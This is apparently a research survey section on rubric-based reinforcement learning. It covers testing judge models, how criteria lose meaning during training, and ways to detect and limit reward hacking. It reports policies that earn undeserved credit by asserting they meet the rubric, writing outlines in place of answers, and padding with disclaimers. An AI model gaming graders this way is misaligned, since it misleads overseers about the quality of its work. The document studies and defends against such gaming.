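Coarse scales, easy criteria and weak judges need different fixes, so it helps to know which one is causing the problem. A developer can test this with a few hundred pairs of responses near the top of the current policy's range, where the better response in each pair is already known. Experts can rank some pairs. On problems with checkable answers, the developer can pair a right response with a wrong one from the same policy, as JudgeBench does, and hide the answer from the judge. The developer can also plant one flaw, such as a changed dose, in a copy of a good response.

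The same judge then grades each pair in three ways: with the ordinary reward, side by side on the existing criteria only, and on a new criterion that describes the actual difference. In the side-by-side comparison, the judge sees the pair in both orders and may declare a tie.

| Ceiling | Ordinary reward | Side by side, existing criteria | Criterion naming the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse scale | Mostly ties | Mostly right | Mostly right |
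| Easy criteria | Mostly ties at full marks | Mostly ties | Mostly right |
| Weak judge | Ties or near-random order | Near-random or reversed by position | Often wrong |

A grader's accuracy has to be compared with chance. With 400 pairs, a grader that guesses every time will score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so the test can easily distinguish 60% accuracy from guessing. Norman (2026) evaluated 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026, and found that correcting for chance agreement lowered their scores on one popular benchmark by 33 to 41 points.

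If the judge looks weak, the developer can rerun the cases it got wrong, using the same judge and judges from other model families. If the same judge's verdicts change between calls, that points to random error, which averaging reduces. If the other judges repeat the mistake much more often than chance, a panel of judges won't help, and the developer needs a tool, a reference or a more specific criterion.

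One grader can have all three problems. The last column should be checked first, because a finer scale or a harder rubric will only add noise if the grader can't apply a criterion that describes the difference between the responses. Results should also be split by topic, since a grader that is excellent at judging clarity may be poor at judging drug interactions.

Planted flaws tend to be cruder than the differences between two real answers, so testing a judge on them makes it look better than it is. Expert rankings avoid this problem as long as the experts can tell the responses apart. When they no longer can, the judge can only be tested on planted flaws and problems with checkable answers. A judge that fails these tests is clearly too weak, but passing them doesn't show that it judges other responses correctly.

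## How criteria change meaning once a model is trained on them

A judge that applies a criterion correctly at the start of training can become a poor grader as training changes the responses it grades. In item response theory, a criterion's difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular population of responses performs on it. Training on the criterion changes that population, so estimates made from the starting policy's responses may no longer hold.

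Suppose the warfarin rubric requires a list of the warning signs of bleeding. Before training, the answers that include this list are mostly careful ones, which also tend to get doses and interactions right. Training rewards the list, and the policy learns to attach the same five symptoms to every answer about a medicine. Nearly all answers now meet the criterion, but the list is no longer evidence that the rest of the answer is careful.

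Exam designers use the term parameter drift for a change over time in a question's difficulty or discrimination (how well it separates strong students from weak ones). They call a leaked question a compromised item, because weak students can pass it from memory. The statistical sign of such changes is differential item functioning, which means that two groups of equal ability have different chances of passing the same question. In training, the two groups are responses from before and after the policy learned the criterion.

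### How a shortcut removes information

Suppose that a share $s$ of the responses that ought to fail a criterion now pass it through a shortcut, whatever their quality. In the four-parameter model, $s$ takes the place of the lower limit $c$. If the judge makes no wrongful fails, the information at the criterion's own difficulty is

$$I(b) = \frac{a^2}{4} \cdot \frac{1 - s}{1 + s}$$

If its discrimination is 1.5, the criterion starts with a pass rate of 50% at that level and information of 0.56. When $s$ is 0.5, the pass rate rises to 75% and the information falls to 0.19. When $s$ is 0.9, the pass rate is 95% and the information is 0.03.

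The discrimination can even turn negative if weak responses use the shortcut more. Suppose a criterion has difficulty 3, and responses of quality 2 pass it 18% of the time while responses of quality 4 pass it 82% of the time. If the weaker responses use the shortcut 90% of the time and the stronger ones never do, the weaker ones' pass rate rises to 92%, and GRPO reinforces them. But a negative estimate doesn't prove exploitation. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) found positive discrimination for only 37 of 41 Atari games used to compare AI methods.

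Online homework shows a similar effect in people, because students can copy. *A New Item Response Theory Model for Open-Ended Online Homework* (2015) found that the ordinary two-parameter model gave many questions a discrimination near zero. Once the model accounted for traits such as copying, the questions looked harder and more of them had positive discrimination, so they still measured something that copying had hidden.

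### Credit for content that isn't there

The most dramatic example for rubrics is a baseline in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), trained on science questions. The policy first imitated answers from a stronger model, which could see the rubric and was told to maximize the score. It then trained on rubric rewards from a 32-billion-parameter judge. After 600 steps, all eight responses received full credit in 41.2% of groups.

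That looks like saturation, but a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the responses for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own correctness, length or structure. One response to a physics problem described a derivation without giving it and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks, but gave only 0.65 to another policy's answer that contained formulas.

Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the text that supported each credit. The average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. They don't report how many groups remained tied, so it is unclear how much of the 41.2% was real saturation.

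The proposed method replaces imitation with a stage in which the policy writes its own responses and learns to match the token probabilities of a stronger model that can see the rubric. After rubric training, the policy's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 on regrading, mostly because the search flagged just 1.7% of its responses. The judge regraded too few responses to show whether the stricter instructions would leave honest answers' scores unchanged.

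The policy learned a different shortcut in another run, where the stronger model was told to write a complete answer rather than to maximize the score. The policy wrote outlines telling the reader to "discuss" or "provide" the required content. By step 896, a search flagged 42.6% of responses for this pattern, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how undeserved credit changes during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that three leading models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from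 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The judges often marked a two-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only one part, or gave credit for a claim that the response only implied. The mix of their mistakes barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often instead of finding new kinds.

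### More content, worse answers

A better judge doesn't help if the policy actually meets the criteria and its answers still get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what they reward. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as false statements, had only 8.6%.

Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

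Three leading models then compared the untrained policy with the one trained on medical prompts under the stronger judge. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. Overall quality fell from 4.9 to 3.9.

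These figures may exaggerate the damage. The instructions for judging without a rubric required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench questions, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. The trained policy's extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. Across checkpoints for the same prompt, responses that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01).

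Both studies measured rewards or pass rates and found signs that quality had not kept pace. Neither estimated any criterion's discrimination before and after training, so a fall in discrimination is an inference. The averages could also arise if the criteria still separate better answers from worse ones within a group but the policy loses something the rubric never covered, such as brevity.

To study more directly how reward hacking develops, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. For each of those six, they used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio between having the feature and scoring well without the bonus. A ratio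 of 1 means no association, and a lower ratio means that responses with the feature were less likely to score well. Exploitation began by step 116 in the three runs with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, and at step 301 or later in the three with ratios between 0.53 and 0.86.

The policy therefore learned shortcuts sooner when they didn't conflict with good answers. It might learn to exploit a surface feature that usually accompanies good answers even sooner, which would be a problem for criteria that discriminate well at first. However, there were only six runs, and none tested a feature with a strong positive association with good answers.

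### Limiting each criterion's exposure

Computerized exams use exposure control, which limits how often the computer picks each question, even when that question would be the most informative. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly leaves a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria out of the reward at each training step, dropping the same criteria for every response in a group.

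They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested the policies on rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics, graded by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy and domain | Peak without dropout | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
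| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout made the later decline smaller but didn't prevent it. In every row, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout, although finding the peak requires an independent judge. The medical gains are also uncertain. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with 50% dropout, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than training without dropout. The seven-point gain for the 8B science policy is harder to attribute to chance.

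The effect is limited, probably because the policy still trains on every criterion eventually. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping each criterion with probability $f$ multiplies every response's expected advantage by $1 - f$. The average update therefore keeps the same direction, and a stock phrase that satisfies a criterion still earns credit on average. Dropout also adds noise, especially to advantages that depend on a single criterion.

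Near-duplicate criteria also weaken dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only about one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together raised the late science scores by a further 1.5 to 2.2 points.

### Whether harder or more informative criteria make it worse

Once every response gets full marks on a criterion, that criterion stops affecting training, and the remaining criteria have more influence even if nobody changes the weights. If eight of ten equally weighted criteria are saturated in this way, the other two determine the whole update. If a stock phrase satisfies one of those two, the phrase may now account for about half of the reward differences, up from about a tenth.

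Giving more weight to criteria that divide the responses more can add to this pressure. *Rubric Dropout* includes the only direct test, using POW3R, which raises the weight of criteria with more varied verdicts. On the medical test, POW3R and fixed weights had almost equal peaks, at 31.0 and 31.2, but late in training POW3R averaged 27.0 and fixed weights averaged 28.2. GPT-4o-mini also credited more criteria that Claude rejected with POW3R than with fixed weights.

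This is weak evidence that concentration does harm. It comes from one run of a simplified POW3R without category balancing or smoothing over time, and the difference is smaller than the gap between the two repeated dropout runs. POW3R beat fixed points when Yazdani and colleagues tested policies on rubric scores, but that comparison can't rule out exploitation, since a policy that exploits rubrics would also score well.

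Harder criteria are still useful if shortcuts are equally common at all levels of quality. At quality 3, a criterion of difficulty 3 provides more information than a criterion of difficulty 0 that is unaffected by shortcuts, until the shortcut lets through about 92% of the responses that should fail. The case for harder criteria is much weaker when poor responses use the shortcut more, because a hard criterion can then favor those responses.

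Replacing criteria during training gives the policy less time to learn a shortcut for each one. *EvoRubrics* (2026) writes new criteria within each training step for this reason. Its policies beat those trained on fixed rubrics on several benchmarks, but these results don't directly measure exploitation. Human raters preferred scripts from Tian and colleagues' method, which is more reassuring because the raters didn't depend on the training judge. The method's initial criteria also saturated faster later in training, so a fixed schedule would probably replace criteria too late.

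New criteria help less if they have the same weakness as the old ones. A policy that has learned to claim that it meets a criterion can make the same claim about one it has never encountered, as long as the judge still gives credit for the claim.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for shortcuts in a rubric before the policy learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a response that gets full marks despite a serious flaw. A separate judge confirms the flaw, and another model revises the rubric until the response loses marks. In one example, the original rubric gave full marks to an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia.

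After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics picked the better response in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' refinement method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing flawed responses, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without seeking flaws. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria.

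Policies trained on the revised rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, some by very small margins. They led on all measures that control for length or style, which is indirect evidence that they exploited the rubrics less. But RubricArmor's attacks come from a prompted model, and a policy trained for hundreds of steps might find shortcuts that the prompted model never tries.

### Keeping some criteria and judges out of training

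Developers need an independent check to detect any of this, and a new rubric scored by the same judge isn't enough. In the 8B medical run without dropout, the training judge's score on the held-out criteria kept rising, to 72%, while the score Claude gave peaked around step 240 and then fell. The training judge made similar mistakes on criteria it had never used in training.

A new judge isn't enough either, since Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the trained policy as long as it used the training rubric. A new judge with new criteria can also miss the problem. When the medical policy was trained with the stronger judge, its HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4% to 31.6%. But without a rubric, the panel still preferred the untrained policy's HealthBench answers in 57% of the comparisons where judging with and without a rubric both picked a winner. HealthBench also puts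 76.1% of its weight on rewarding answers for what they include. Some checks should therefore compare whole answers without a rubric.

Another warning sign takes less compute because it doesn't require a judge. The current policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Across four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the gap tracked their panel's rubric score with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and that it indicated a stopping point within 100 steps of that score's peak. Because the gap follows the rubric score, it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

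### Telling true saturation from exploitation

When every response meets a criterion, deleting text from the responses and having the judge grade them again can help show whether the policy has mastered the requirement. If the credit was deserved, it should disappear when the required content is deleted and remain when other text is deleted.

Fan and Yoon ran this check on 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training, using GPT-5.5 to make the deletions. After the required content was deleted, 82.0% of the responses kept their credit from GPT-4o-mini and 69.8% kept it from GPT-5.4-mini. The rates were 93.1% and 95.0% when only generic statements were deleted. Both judges withdrew credit more often when the required content was missing, but most of the credit didn't depend on it.

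The deletion check can't detect criteria that responses really meet without being better overall. For that, the developer can mix saved responses from before and after training, have experts or independent judges rate them without the rubric, and sort them into bands of equal quality. The training judge then grades all of them on the criterion. In band $k$, let $A_k$ of the newer responses pass and $B_k$ fail, let $C_k$ of the older ones pass and $D_k$ fail, and let $N_k$ be the total. The combined odds ratio is

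$$\frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

If the criterion still relates to quality as it did before, the odds ratio is close to 1, even if the criterion's overall pass rate has risen from 50% to 99%. Suppose instead that the pass rate rises from 20 of 100 older responses to 70 of 100 newer ones in a low-quality band, and from 50 of 100 to 85 of 100 in a middle band. The odds ratio across the two bands is then 7.3, so newer responses pass much more easily than older ones of the same quality. The check needs bands that contain both old and new responses. If the policy has improved so much that the two sets no longer overlap in quality, responses from intermediate checkpoints can link them.

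| Credit after deletion | Odds ratio at equal quality | Likely explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Near 1 | True saturation | Add a harder criterion |
| Mostly remains | Well above 1 | The policy exploits a weakness in the judge | Reword the criterion or change the judge |
| Disappears | Well above 1 | The policy adds the content without improving the whole answer | Add criteria about what to avoid |
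| Mostly remains | Near 1 | The judge was too lenient from the start | Reword it and measure its difficulty again |

The result can depend heavily on the judge. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested whether rubrics reward confident answers to tasks that have no valid answer. With the same 45 rubrics, responses and scores, the measured exploit rate ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% depending on how the model that verified the exploits was set up. A developer should therefore repeat both checks with a second judge and have a person read some of the cases where the two judges disagree.
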